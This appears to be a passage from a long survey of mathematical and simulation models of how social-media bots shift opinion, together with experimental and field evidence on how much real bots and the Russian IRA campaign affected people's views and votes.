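A defender's best strategy for winning support against a campaign depends partly on which side has more resources. *Shadowing and shielding* (Romero Moreno, Chakraborty and Brede, 2021) studies two opposing controllers with fixed opinions in the voter model, where one knows the other's targets and tries to win as much of the population as possible. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026) notes that such controllers can represent social media bots. If both have little influence compared with people's ordinary contacts, the controller with more resources should give everyone a base amount and add more for people whom the opponent targets heavily, while a controller with fewer resources should avoid those people.

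Suppose the opponent spends an average of one unit per person and a controller has twice the opponent's budget. By Romero Moreno and colleagues' formula, the controller should spend 1.5 units on somebody the opponent ignores and 4 on somebody who gets 5 from the opponent. Copying the opponent's pattern would mean spending 0 and 10. The best pattern matches the opponent's only when both sides adapt to each other, because each then does best by targeting everyone equally.

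### When individuals differ

The threshold and the cancellation condition both assume that every individual has the same drift and the same response. Singh and colleagues also simulated ten individuals whose drifts and responses differed. Without bots, their long-run beliefs ranged from 0.32 to 0.45, and a bot of strength 0.5 with 20% of everyone's attention raised each belief by 0.04 to 0.07. This changed the order of some individuals. For example, one went from 0.40 to 0.46 and overtook another who went from 0.41 to 0.45.

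That bot's strength was above everyone's initial belief, but a bot whose strength lies between people's beliefs can push them in opposite directions. Suppose Ana and Ben each split their attention equally between themselves and the other, with c2M = 0.5 for both, but c1 is 0.05 for Ana and 0.35 for Ben. Without bots, Ana's belief is 25% and Ben's is 55%. A bot of strength 0.4 with 20% of their attention moves Ana up to 28% and Ben down to 52%, leaving their average at 40%. The pair has no single threshold, because the same bot raises one belief and lowers the other.

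Canceling a bot also becomes harder, because the two bots' pulls must balance at each person's own belief. Against a bot of strength 0.8, a counter-bot that always posts 0 would have to post 2.2 times as often as the bot to keep Ana at 25%, but only 0.45 times as often to keep Ben at 55%, so no single posting rate works for both.

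## People who resist, stay silent or read what a recommender picks

In the models so far, individuals adopt the opinion of whichever source they happen to pick. Real people sometimes refuse to change their minds, ignore accounts very unlike themselves or keep quiet when they feel outnumbered, and many see only the posts a platform chooses for them. Researchers have built each of these effects into models with bots. These models are usually too complicated to solve exactly, so most results come from computer simulations.

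### People who resist changing their minds

Vega-Oliveros, Grande and colleagues (2021), in *Bi-layer voter model*, give each individual a level of tolerance as well as an opinion. Tolerant individuals adopt any opinion they pick, as in the voter model, but intolerant ones adopt an opposing opinion only with probability g. One update has two steps:

1. The individual copies the tolerance of a random neighbor in one network.
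2. The individual picks a random neighbor in a second network and considers that neighbor's opinion. An intolerant individual who switches opinion also becomes tolerant.

Without bots, intolerance dies out in a number of rounds proportional to (ln N)/g. Copying tolerance is as likely to create an intolerant individual as to remove one, but each time an intolerant individual switches opinion, the number of intolerant individuals falls by one. Once everyone is tolerant, the population follows the ordinary voter model and needs about N rounds to reach consensus.

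This outcome changes when Vega-Oliveros and colleagues add bots that all hold the same opinion and count as intolerant. If g is above zero, everyone ends up sharing the bots' opinion and being intolerant of the other one. Individuals can adopt both the opinion and the intolerance from bots. They then reject most opposing opinions, so their resistance protects the bots' opinion, while tolerant opponents accept it the first time they hear it.

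Resistance can still delay the bots. Near the end, the time to consensus is roughly ln N divided by the smaller of the bots' share of all accounts and a second rate, which is about g/2 when bots are few. The table gives the result for 10,000 accounts, 1% of them bots.

| Chance that an intolerant individual accepts an opposing opinion (g) | Approximate rounds until the bots win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 920 |
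| 0.1 | 920 |
| 0.01 | 1,800 |
| 0.001 | 18,000 |

With so few bots, even people who reject nine opposing opinions out of ten barely slow the bots down, because the bots' small share of accounts already limits the pace. Simulations on two types of random network with 10,000 individuals were consistent with the result that the bots always win when g is above zero. The simulations were too slow to run for g below 0.1, so the long delays in the last two rows come from the equations alone.

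At g = 0, the bots still make everyone intolerant, but the remaining opponents then never switch. If bots are 10% of accounts and individuals start evenly divided in both opinion and tolerance, about 37% of individuals end up permanently opposed to the bots, according to the equations.

Stubborn people, who never change their minds, can limit bots to winning a fixed share of the population indefinitely, but resistant people, who change theirs very rarely, eventually give in. Over the length of a campaign, the two groups are hard to tell apart. Someone with g = 0.001 who hears one opinion a day, half of them opposing, would switch about once in five and a half years if their tolerance never changed.

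The result that everyone ends up intolerant depends on the assumption that people copy a bot's temperament. Without that assumption, one-sided bots would still win over a finite population in which everyone occasionally changes opinion, but they would not make people intolerant.

### Why a less active bot can spread a belief further

In the voter model, more posts and more followers always help a bot. Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, found the opposite in a model where people listen only to those who resemble them, which they adapted from political scientist Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads.

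Each of 144 individuals holds three beliefs, each with three possible values. One belief might be about the origin of the coronavirus, with three competing theories as its values. The individuals form a ring, and each is linked to the 12 nearest. At each step, one individual sends a neighbor a message about a belief on which they differ. The neighbor adopts the sender's value with a probability equal to the share of beliefs the two have in common, so people who have no beliefs in common never influence each other.

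The bot has three fixed beliefs, one of which nobody else holds at the start. The bot's success is the share of individuals who end up with that belief.

A bot that persuades its contacts too quickly can cut them off from their friends. Suppose the bot's three beliefs are X, 1 and 1, Ana's are 2, 1 and 3, and Ben's are 2, 3 and 3. Ben has no link to the bot. Ana shares one belief with the bot and two with Ben. If the bot quickly persuades her of everything, she has nothing in common with Ben and can never pass X on to him. If the bot has persuaded her only of X, she still agrees with Ben on the third belief, and he will accept X from her with probability 1/3.

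Keijzer and Mäs varied the share of individuals linked to the bot and the chance that the bot sends the next message, each from 5% to 95%. They ran each of the 100 combinations 25 times. On average, bots with more links and more messages persuaded fewer people. In a regression fitted to the results, the share who adopted the foreign belief falls from about 94% for the weakest bot to 56% for the strongest.

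In some of their figures, the bot sends 15% of messages and the share of individuals linked to it rises from 5% to 95%. Adopters without a link then fall from 79% to 4%, while adopters with a link rise from 5% to 73%. These percentages fit the other results only if they are shares of the whole population. In that case, indirect influence does not collapse despite the drop from 79% to 4%, because about four-fifths of unlinked individuals adopt the belief either way. Total adoption falls from 84% to 77% because nearly all of the bot's own contacts adopt the belief in the first case, but only about three-quarters do in the second.

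The bot's posting rate has a larger effect. When the bot is linked to 95% of individuals, the share of adopters among its contacts falls from 84% to 55% as it becomes more active. At the start, 44% of individuals have nothing in common with the bot, so they can accept its belief only from other people. Contacts who drop the belief also need friends to remind them of it. Neither can happen if the population has already split into groups that no longer listen to each other.

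The pattern held on grids, on networks with one-way links, on networks with random shortcuts, and when individuals sent each message to all their neighbors at once. It reversed only when the bot was linked to just the one-twelfth of individuals with the fewest links, where posting more made it slightly more successful.

These results compare final states, in which nobody can influence anybody else. Reaching that state takes longer with a weak bot, so an operator with a deadline might still prefer a more active one. The model also has no random changes of belief, which could give people in separate groups something in common and let them influence each other again. Keijzer and Mäs point out that the effect has not been tested directly outside simulations.

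### When people who feel outnumbered fall silent

Bots can also change what people say without changing what they think. In the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's "spiral of silence" theory, people who sense that others disagree with them become less willing to speak. Their silence makes their side look smaller, so more of them fall silent. A confident minority can then appear to be the majority.

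Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, simulate this with individuals whose private opinions never change. Each one has a fixed willingness to self-censor, between 0 and 1, and a level of confidence that changes as follows:

1. The individual counts the neighbors who are speaking in favor of their opinion and those speaking against it. The difference, divided by the total, is a number between −1 and 1.
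2. The individual adds this number to a running total, which cannot fall below 0.
3. Confidence is 2/(1 + e^(−total)) − 1, which lies between 0 and 1. (The printed formula omits the −1.)
4. The individual speaks if confidence exceeds willingness to self-censor, and otherwise stays silent.

For example, someone with a running total of 0.5 has a confidence of 0.24 and speaks if their willingness to self-censor is 0.2. If three of their four speaking neighbors disagree with them, the total falls by 0.5 to zero and they fall silent. Someone who starts with a total of 5 would fall silent after ten such rounds.

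Silent neighbors do not count in the first step, so each person who stops speaking makes the opposing side look stronger to their neighbors. Once everyone on one side is silent, they hear only the other side, and their totals stay at zero.

An earlier version of the model, published in 2019, included bots. In a highly polarized population, bots that made up 2–4% of accounts were enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on their position and the network's density. If the population is evenly split, as in Cabrera and colleagues' simulations, each side would prevail half of the time without bots, so the bots would have raised their side's chance only from about 50% to 67%.

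In the voter model, the same share of one-sided bots would eventually convert every individual if nobody on the other side were stubborn. In the silence model, bots convert nobody, but they can remove one side from public debate just as completely, and this can be harder to undo. After a spiral of silence, the silenced side still hears only opposing voices once the bots leave, so it stays silent, whereas in a voter model with stubborn people on both sides, the average opinion drifts back to the level those people would maintain without bots.

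The structure of the network affects how far silence spreads. Cabrera and colleagues simulated 1,000 individuals without bots and kept the total density of links constant. One opinion was more likely to go silent across the whole network when communities had more links to one another. When the population was divided into more and smaller communities, the minority was more likely to keep speaking somewhere. This suggests that bots in a fragmented network would have to sway many communities separately. These results held only when the minority made up at least about 30% of the population. Smaller minorities went silent almost everywhere.

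Silence also matters in models where opinions do change. *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) extends DeGroot's averaging model so that people with minority opinions become silent. A bot never becomes silent, so its share of the posts grows when people do. If somebody follows nine people and one bot, and all post equally often, the bot supplies 10% of the posts. If five of the nine people stop posting, the bot's share doubles to 20%, even though it posts no more than before. Its influence weight in the voter model would rise in the same way.

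### When a recommender chooses the posts

On most large platforms, a recommender system ranks the posts each user sees, often by how likely the user is to respond. *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction* (Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian, 2022) proposes that a bot can influence people indirectly by changing what the recommender learns about them.

One simulation had 100 individuals with opinions between 0 and 1, drawn from a bell curve around 0.5, and one bot whose opinion was always 0.8. At each step, the recommender shows each individual one opinion expressed by someone else. Individuals update their own opinion only if they engage with the one they see, for instance by liking it. They are more likely to engage with opinions close to their own and with opinions far from 0.5, and distance from 0.5 has four times the weight. It adds 48 percentage points to the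 chance of engagement for a post at 0.8, but only 16 for a post at 0.6. In voter-model terms, an extreme bot has a higher influence weight than a moderate person.

People update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, with a discount for limited trust. Each encounter with the bot multiplies the odds corresponding to a person's opinion by 1.27, so someone at 0.5 moves to 0.56 after one encounter and to 0.92 after ten. People who agree make each other more extreme under this rule, whereas in the averaging model the bot could never move this person past its own opinion of 0.8.

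Pescetelli and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times with the bot and 100 times without it, using the same random numbers, so the bot was the only initial difference. The bot moved the average opinion by more than ten percentage points. After 300 steps, individual opinions differed by 11 to 15 points between the two conditions.

The paper's title overstates how indirect the bot's influence was. The recommender could show the bot's posts to anyone, and on average, two individuals engaged with them at each step. Over the 90 steps after the recommender started working, that is about 180 direct contacts, or almost two per individual. When Pescetelli and colleagues removed the bot after 40 steps, the shift at step 100 was much smaller, so the effect depended on continued contact.

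The simulation also does not isolate the recommender's contribution. The recommender predicts engagement from the distance between the individual's opinion and the post's, using a single coefficient. This coefficient averaged −4.86 without the bot and −4.08 with it, so distance affected the predictions slightly less when the bot was present. But the closest opinion gets the highest prediction in both cases, so if the recommender always shows the top-ranked post, this difference alone would not change what anyone sees. Without a further condition in which people see random posts, the shift in opinions could come entirely from direct contact with the bot and from people passing its opinion on.

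Plain copying would produce a larger shift. Suppose 100 individuals, half of whom hold opinion 1, follow the voter model on a complete network with one bot of weight 1 that posts opinion 1 four times out of five. After 90 rounds, the average share holding opinion 1 has risen by 18 percentage points. One account in a hundred can therefore move everybody even without a recommender. Pescetelli and colleagues argue that real systems, which infer one user's tastes from the behavior of others, may be open to the distortion they describe. That is plausible, but their recommender is too simple to confirm it.

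### Learning from evidence as well as from people

People can also check what they hear against other information. In *Social Media Networks, Fake News, and Polarization*, Azzimonti and Fernandes (2018) include unbiased evidence in their model and ask whether it protects a population from bots. People in the model try to learn a number between 0 and 1, such as how effective a policy is, and its true value is 0.5 in most simulations.

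An individual's belief consists of two counts, one of evidence that the value is high and one of evidence that it is low. Their opinion is the first count divided by the sum of the two. In each period, everybody receives one piece of unbiased evidence and adds 1 to one of the counts. If any of their sources are active, they then replace half of each count with the average of those sources' counts. In every period, one bot adds 25 to its "high" count and another adds 25 to its "low" count.

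A person who gives half their attention to real evidence ends up close to the bot's opinion, not halfway between it and the truth, because people in this model absorb a source's certainty along with its opinion. If their only other source is the "high" bot, which is always active and adds 1 to its "high" count each period, their opinion is about 0.98 after 100 periods. Each period, they replace half of their own counts with half of the bot's. This removes half of the contrary evidence they have collected, since the bot has almost none to add, while their "high" count keeps growing with the bot's.

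Azzimonti and Fernandes ran the model on an artificial network of 3,991 accounts, designed to resemble Twitter. Only 15% of individuals followed a bot, and everyone else could detect bots and ignore them. They simulated 1,233 versions of the network, changing which accounts followed each of the two bots. Opinion averaged 0.51 across all versions, almost exactly right, but ranged from 0.03 to 0.97 in single versions. The bots canceled out only on average, because one usually had more followers, or better-connected ones, than the other.

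Misinformation here is the average squared distance between people's opinions and the truth. Its mean was 0.08, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Polarization, which is high when people form large groups with very different opinions, averaged only 0.08 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The more unequal the bots' influence was, the more misinformation and the less polarization there was, because most people moved toward the same wrong answer.

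The second result depends partly on where the truth lies. If the truth is 0.5, two equally strong bots that push toward 0 and 1 leave the average near the right answer. With the truth at 0.8, misinformation in some versions reached 0.6, more than twice the previous highest value. Two opposing campaigns of equal strength therefore protect people from error only if the truth is halfway between them. *Agents of Discord* (Lu and Lee, 2024) also simulates bots from different ideological camps and focuses on how they deepen divisions.

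In the voter model, a bot's posting rate can substitute for the number of bots, because the formulas depend only on the two multiplied together. In Azzimonti and Fernandes's model, the number of bots matters more. Ten bots that each send 5 signals per period produced about 20% more polarization than two that each send 25, although the total number of signals was the same. Individuals divide their attention among accounts, not posts, so more bots take up more of their followers' attention. A higher posting rate only makes each bot extreme sooner, and raising it above 25 made little further difference.

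Azzimonti and Fernandes also tried a rule under which people listen only to accounts whose opinions lie within a fixed distance of their own. The smaller the distance, the lower the typical misinformation and polarization, which is the opposite of the effect in Keijzer and Mäs's model. People who find nobody close enough rely entirely on the unbiased evidence, which moves them toward the truth, and they then start listening again to others who have moved the same way. The rule protects people because they have a reliable source outside the network. Its effect also depends on their starting opinions, which Azzimonti and Fernandes spread evenly from 0 to 1. They expect bots to do better if many people begin with extreme views.

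### Language models in place of rules

A fixed rule for updating opinions does not depend on what a message says. In a growing number of simulations, each individual is instead a language model that reads the others' messages and writes its own. Comparing these simulations with the voter model mainly requires knowing whether the language models copy others, follow majorities or keep their own opinions.

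Language models in conversation don't seem to simply copy each other's opinions. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fits two classical models, DeGroot's and Friedkin–Johnsen's, to conversations among language models on a neutral topic. In DeGroot's model, people average the opinions they hear. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, they also always give some weight to the opinion they started with. Both described the conversations well, and the outcome depended on the language models' initial stances, how much weight they gave their own opinions and how easily others influenced them. When five different language models talked to each other, some mediated between the extremes. All five date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

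*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that the Friedkin–Johnsen model works only for some families of language models. In those families, a model's "anchor", the opinion that keeps pulling it back, is the one it started with. In others, the anchor is a different opinion, and the group can end up outside the range of its initial opinions, which neither copying nor averaging can produce.

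An anchor acts like a stubborn account that only one individual hears. Suppose individuals give 20% of their attention to an anchor at 0.3, 10% to a bot that always holds 1, and the rest to each other. The average settles at 0.53, whereas without anchors the bot would eventually bring everyone to 1. If the same individuals start at 0.6 and there is no bot, the average falls to 0.3, and an observer might wrongly attribute that fall to a hidden campaign.

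The anchor often seems to reflect what the model learned in training. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* cites earlier work by Chuang and colleagues, whose networks of language models tended toward accurate agreement and split only when the instructions induced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports one's existing view. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a review of this research, adds that language models told to argue for a particular perspective drift back toward their own biases. A simulated population may therefore resist a bot's false claim because of facts the model learned in training, which real people may not know.

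Group size also matters. One study reviewed in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* found that interaction can strengthen, create or overturn individual biases, and that the effect does not grow in proportion to the number of participants. This resembles a majority effect more than the voter model, in which each source has the same influence however many others agree with it. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) uses a majority rule as its baseline to compare simple rule-followers with language models under social pressure.

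For bots, the most relevant experiment may be *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026). Language models that read a shared feed came to use similar words, but spreading a message over more sources had no reliable advantage when the readers saw it equally often. This agrees with the voter model, where only the total weight counts, but not with Azzimonti and Fernandes's simulations. It is weak evidence about opinions, though, because models can use similar words without changing their opinions.

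### What is robust and what reverses

The most robust conclusion is that a few accounts that never change their opinion can move a much larger population, including people who never hear from them. This holds in models with resistant people, people who ignore those unlike themselves, a recommender or unbiased evidence. In the silence model, it holds for what people say but not for what they think. The size of the effect varies widely. One-sided bots win everybody over only if everyone can still be persuaded and somebody they listen to can still reach them. They fail to do so when some people never change, when groups have stopped talking to each other or when people have personal anchors.

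The conclusion that more posts always mean more influence is the least robust. Posting more reduces influence when people stop listening to those who have become too different from them, and influence levels off when people divide their attention among accounts. For the same reason, the number of accounts multiplied by their weight is not a reliable measure of a campaign's influence. The voter model assumes that people's attention to a source does not depend on whether they agree with it, and most of the reversals appear when that assumption fails.

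The order of events also matters more than in the voter model, where the average opinion eventually stops depending on its starting point as long as fixed accounts are present. A population that has split into separate groups, or in which one side has fallen silent, keeps the effects of an early campaign after the bots are gone. The voter formulas are therefore more likely to be wrong about what happens after bots are removed than about the direction in which active bots push opinion.

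## What studies of real people say about the influence of bots

A bot's influence weight w has to come from studies of people, because opinion data alone can't distinguish many ignored bots from a few trusted ones. Most studies measure something close to w. Researchers have asked whether people copy each other, whether a few planted accounts can sway a group, and whether voters who saw more of a campaign changed their minds more. These are different questions, because a post can reach a million people without persuading any of them, and persuading someone who already supported the same candidate changes no votes.

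### Elections as a test of copying

Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues (2014), in *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?*, tested a noisy voter model on US presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. They used census data to place each individual in the county where they live and the county where they work. In the model, an individual copies somebody from their home county half of the time and somebody from their work county the other half, with some random error.

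Over those years the national result changed between elections, but the spread of county vote shares around it stayed near 11 percentage points. Nearby counties also voted alike, and the similarity faded slowly with distance. The model reproduces both patterns at an intermediate level of noise. With too little noise, copying makes all the counties alike, and with too much, neighboring counties stop resembling each other. Fernández-Gracia and colleagues chose the noise level to match the spread, so that match is little evidence for the model. The match with distance is better evidence because they did not use distance in the fitting.

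They also started the model from the 2000 results and compared its predictions with the 2004 results. For 80% of counties, the predicted gap to the national average was between 0.6 and 1.5 times the real one, so a county ten points more Democratic than the country would usually be predicted to be between 6 and 15 points more Democratic. But most counties keep their political lean from one election to the next, so a forecast that repeated the 2000 results would probably have done well too.

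In a longer test, Pérez, Fernández-Gracia and colleagues (*Persistence in voting behavior*, 2015) simulated nine elections, starting from the results of 1980. They looked at strongholds, which are counties where a party's vote share stays above its national average. After seven elections the model still identified more than half of the strongholds, with fewer than 20% false positives. A version without commuting found more of them but also mislabeled a growing number of other counties. The model missed an abrupt change in the number of strongholds after 2008, which Pérez and colleagues attributed to outside forces they had left out.

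The model of Fernández-Gracia and colleagues does not include forces such as a national bot campaign. It treats everything other than conversation, including the media, as noise that averages zero and differs at random between groups of commuters. A campaign that pushed the whole country in one direction would show up in the national average, which they did not try to predict, so even a perfect fit would provide no evidence about bots.

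The fit does suggest how fast opinions move. The simulated counties drifted as fast as the real ones with about ten rounds between elections, or 2.5 a year. At that pace, 21 one-sided bots would need 20 rounds, or eight years, to raise support for their opinion among 1,000 individuals from 40% to 60%. The pace comes from fitting the model rather than counting conversations, but it makes it seem unlikely that a handful of bots could change opinions quickly.

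Later work has mostly changed the model instead of testing it again. In *Social Influence with Recurrent Mobility with multiple options*, Michaud and Szilva (2018) pointed out that the model fails where a party has almost no voters, because the noise can make a probability negative. They fixed this and allowed for more than two parties, but did not apply the new version to real elections. For Japan, *Mean Field Voter Model of Election to the House of Representatives* (2017) divides the electorate into fixed supporters and floating voters who copy others, and estimates the size of each group from the vote shares. The fixed supporters are equivalent to stubborn agents, and their loyalty is one obstacle to a bot's influence.

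Starnini and colleagues describe European survey data in which the distribution of opinions varies less from year to year than between countries or topics, even though people surveyed repeatedly often change their answers. Copying in the voter model produces the same pattern in a large population, but so would any process in which individual changes cancel out.

### How people respond to each other in experiments

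Individuals in the voter model adopt the opinion they have just heard, but people in experiments usually don't. Starnini and colleagues review experiments in which subjects state an opinion, see somebody else's and may then revise their own. Subjects most often keep their opinion, less often move part of the way toward the other one, and least often adopt it outright. In one of these experiments, the choice between the three depended on how confident the two people were, not on how far apart their opinions were.

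If people are equally reluctant to adopt opinions from every source, the voter model still works largely as before, since opinions only change more slowly. Greater reluctance to adopt opinions from bots would lower the bots' weight.

The larger dispute is about the exponent q, which sets how fast a group's influence grows with its size. In the voter model, q is 1. Suppose bots make up 5% of someone's contacts, nobody else shares the bots' opinion, and unanimous contacts always persuade. The chance of adopting the bots' opinion is then 22% if q is 0.5, 5% if q is 1 and 0.25% if q is 2. Starnini and colleagues cite evidence for values on both sides of 1. Experiments tend to find values below 1 when people have no strong views, and above 1 when others contradict what they already believe. One reanalysis favored the higher values, but its evidence barely distinguished them from 1.

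Most voters already have a view, so politics is more like the experiments in which people started with an opinion than those in which they didn't. If the results carry over to politics, small groups of bots have less influence than the voter model suggests, and bots may have more influence on new topics, where people haven't made up their minds.

Galesic and Stein (2017), in *Statistical Physics Models of Belief Dynamics*, compared three rules for how people change their beliefs: copying a random contact, following the majority of one's contacts, and following one trusted person. They used repeated surveys of 80 residents of an MIT dormitory during the 2008 election season and 94 online participants during the 2016 primaries. Simple models predicted real changes of belief to some extent, but only when they included realistic networks, starting beliefs and personal preferences. The samples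 are too small to settle which rule is right in general.

### Planted accounts that never give in

Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) put bots into a voting game in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*. They recruited 2,520 people online. Each game had 24 players in two parties of 12 and lasted four minutes. Players could change their voting intention at any time while watching a poll of a few other players. If a party got more than 60% of the final vote, its members earned 2 and the other party's members earned 0.5. If neither did, nobody earned anything, so players had a reason to give in to the other party when it looked likely to win.

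The bots always showed an intention to vote for their own party. In the baseline games, every poll contained three players from each party.

| Who influences whom | Mean vote share of the favored party | Games in which a party passed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls, no bots | 48% (neither side favored) | 55% |
| Network favors one party, no bots | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots, all for one party | 53% | 18% |
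| Players mostly see their own party, no bots | 51% (neither side favored) | 15% |
| Bots on both sides | 50% (neither side favored) | 0% |

The last row agrees with the voter model, in which stubborn agents on both sides prevent lasting consensus. The third row differs from the model, in which six bots on one side would eventually win everybody over. They would do so quickly because they make up a quarter of the players. In the game, the bots raised their party's vote share to only three percentage points above an even split, a gain of less than one vote out of 24. Their party did not win significantly more often than the other, and agreement became much rarer.

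The players' behavior explains the difference. According to MIT News' *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters*, players almost always backed their own side when the poll showed it winning or tied, and about half switched when the other side looked set to win. In a poll of six people, then, almost nobody switches when three support the opposing party, and about half switch when four do. Players who copied a random person from the same poll would switch 50% and 67% of the time, respectively.

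People reacted when the support they saw reached a threshold, which also explains why placement mattered so much. Rearranging who saw whose intentions, without any bots, shifted the vote more than six bots did. A party gained most by showing just enough support to people who were close to giving in, and wasted its influence on people it had already convinced.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an even sharper threshold. The researchers placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then planted participants who always used a different one.

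The committed minority failed in the five groups where it was smaller than 25%, and on average only 6% of the other players were using its name at the end. In the five groups with a minority of 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single additional person made the difference between failure and success. The pattern fits a model in which people remember roughly their last 12 encounters and choose the name most likely to earn a reward. In that model, the tipping point for large groups is 24.3%.

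The voter model has no threshold like the 25% in this experiment. A minority of 20% would convert about 98% of the others within 20 rounds, and a smaller one would do the same more slowly. But the players in the experiment were choosing a convention, so their goal was to match others, and they lost money by being the first to change. People rarely face such a direct penalty for changing their opinion on immigration or a tax. Centola and colleagues do not expect the threshold to be 25% everywhere and say that stronger attachment to the old convention would raise it slightly.

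If the threshold depends on the share of encounters, a few very active bots could reach it. In a community of 300 people, a single bot that posts 100 times as often as each person supplies a quarter of the posts. But readers may count distinct people rather than posts, in which case 100 repeated posts from one account would count once.

Both experiments show how accounts that never give in can affect a group when people take them for ordinary participants. They don't measure the weight of bots, because a planted player's vote or name looked like anyone else's and therefore had a weight of 1 by design.

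### Researchers' own bots on Twitter

Starnini and colleagues describe field experiments in which researchers ran their own bots on Twitter. In one, Munger (2017) had bots reply to users who had posted racist tweets. Whether this reduced the racism depended on the bot's profile. The same message can therefore have more influence from one bot than from another, depending on who seems to be sending it.

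In a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, conservatives who saw a bot reshare content from the other political side became more extreme in their own views. Giving the bot a positive weight in the voter model can't represent this, because hearing an opinion in that model never makes people less likely to hold it. This is also not the usual result. Starnini and colleagues report that such backfire effects have not been reproduced reliably, and that in one controlled experiment they highlight, people moved toward others' opinions more often than away from them.

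In a 2017 study, Mønsted and colleagues used bots to control how many different sources exposed users to a hashtag. A model in which users adopt a hashtag once enough sources have exposed them to it fit their behavior better than one in which each exposure is a separate chance to adopt it. This suggests that several accounts posting once each have more influence than one account posting several times, whereas in the voter model only the total number of posts matters. Adopting a hashtag takes little effort, though, so it is weak evidence that anyone's opinion changed.

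### Who sees what bots post

Most research on automated propaganda is about how people use it rather than how it affects opinion, as Pote (2024) notes in a short review. Counts of bots' posts or shares measure the bots' activity or, at best, their reach.

Aldayel and Magdy (2022), in *Characterizing the role of bots’ in polarized stance on social media*, looked for a link between bots and people's opinions. They took more than 4,000 Twitter users who had expressed a stance on one of seven topics, including abortion, Brexit and climate change, and collected the about 19 million accounts that these users followed, retweeted, mentioned or replied to. They then trained a program to predict each user's stance from these accounts and checked how many of the accounts most useful for the prediction were bots.

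Bots appeared among the useful accounts, but their role was minimal compared with that of influential and famous accounts. The link was also stronger for bots that users merely followed than for bots they replied to or retweeted. Studies that count only replies and retweets therefore miss people who read without responding, and in the voter model reading is enough for a person to be influenced.

People tend to follow accounts they already agree with, so data on bots' followers make bots look more influential than they are. The weak link between following bots and sharing their opinions is therefore some evidence that bots persuaded few of their followers directly. This evidence does not cover opinions that started with a bot and reached people through a friend.

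Aldayel and Magdy also cite work by Ng and Carley on tweets about the coronavirus vaccine between April 2020 and May 2021, in which bots switched sides more often than other accounts. Switching sides undoes much of a bot's earlier effect, so a real bot can have less lasting influence than a stubborn agent with the same audience.

Real campaigns may not promote an opinion at all. One study examined a network of bots that flooded the Syrian civil war's hashtags with unrelated topics during the war. Centola and colleagues cite research on China's "50 Cent Party", whose members reportedly post anonymously to celebrate national pride and distract people from grievances. Such distraction can work without changing anyone's opinion, so a model in which people choose between 0 and 1 cannot represent it.

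### Did exposure change votes?

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on an actual campaign. The Internet Research Agency, an organization closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans before the 2016 presidential election. These accounts were not necessarily automated, but they acted much like the bots in the models because they promoted a position and did not adopt the opinions of the people they addressed.

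Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 US Twitter users several times between April 2016 and the election and linked the answers to the posts in each person's Twitter feed. They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the Russian accounts' posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

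Exposure was very uneven, with 1% of respondents receiving 70% of it and 10% receiving 98%. The median respondent saw none of the posts in the last month. People who called themselves strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats and independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* similarly reports that bots promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory had a lower computed impact per bot than others, probably because so many of their followers already agreed with them.

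Most respondents did not follow the Russian accounts. They saw the posts mainly because ordinary people retweeted them, and by election day retweets made up 75–80% of exposure. The voter model predicts that bots reach people indirectly in this way.

Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers before the campaign with their answers just before the election. People who had seen more Russian posts did not change their positions on eight policy issues, or their view of how far apart the candidates were, in any consistent way. For 17 of 18 outcomes, the data rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The estimated effect on the vote was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

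The top of that interval is a gain of 0.78 points among Twitter users. About 21% of US adults used Twitter, so this comes to 0.16 points among all adults if users voted at the same rate as everyone else. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would shift by 0.33 points. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, which Eady and colleagues call his narrowest win, but he won Michigan by only about 0.2 points. Even at the top of the interval, the direct effect on Twitter users could have decided Michigan but not Wisconsin, and Hillary Clinton would have needed more than those two states to win.

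The study is observational and covers a single platform. Most of the exposure was concentrated in 1% of respondents, only about 15 people, so the study provides little evidence about how heavy exposure affects people who are still undecided.

Other evidence suggests that a large effect is unlikely. Eady and colleagues cite experiments in which targeted campaign advertising moved votes by around 0.7 percentage points, an estimate not clearly different from zero. Starnini and colleagues describe experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election in which users saw fewer posts from politically like-minded sources for three months, but their attitudes did not become less polarized. Meta was taking special measures against misinformation at the time, so the result may not apply to other periods. Still, if changing people's feeds for three months affected their attitudes so little,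 a few bot posts a day are unlikely to do more.

### What weight the evidence allows

The result for the Russian campaign does not prove that its posts persuaded nobody, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that people form their view by copying a random political post from their feed, and that news media and politicians together would leave them evenly split. The Russian accounts supplied about 4 of 145 such posts, or 2.8%. If every post counted equally, the Russian posts would raise support for Trump by 1.4 points in the long run.

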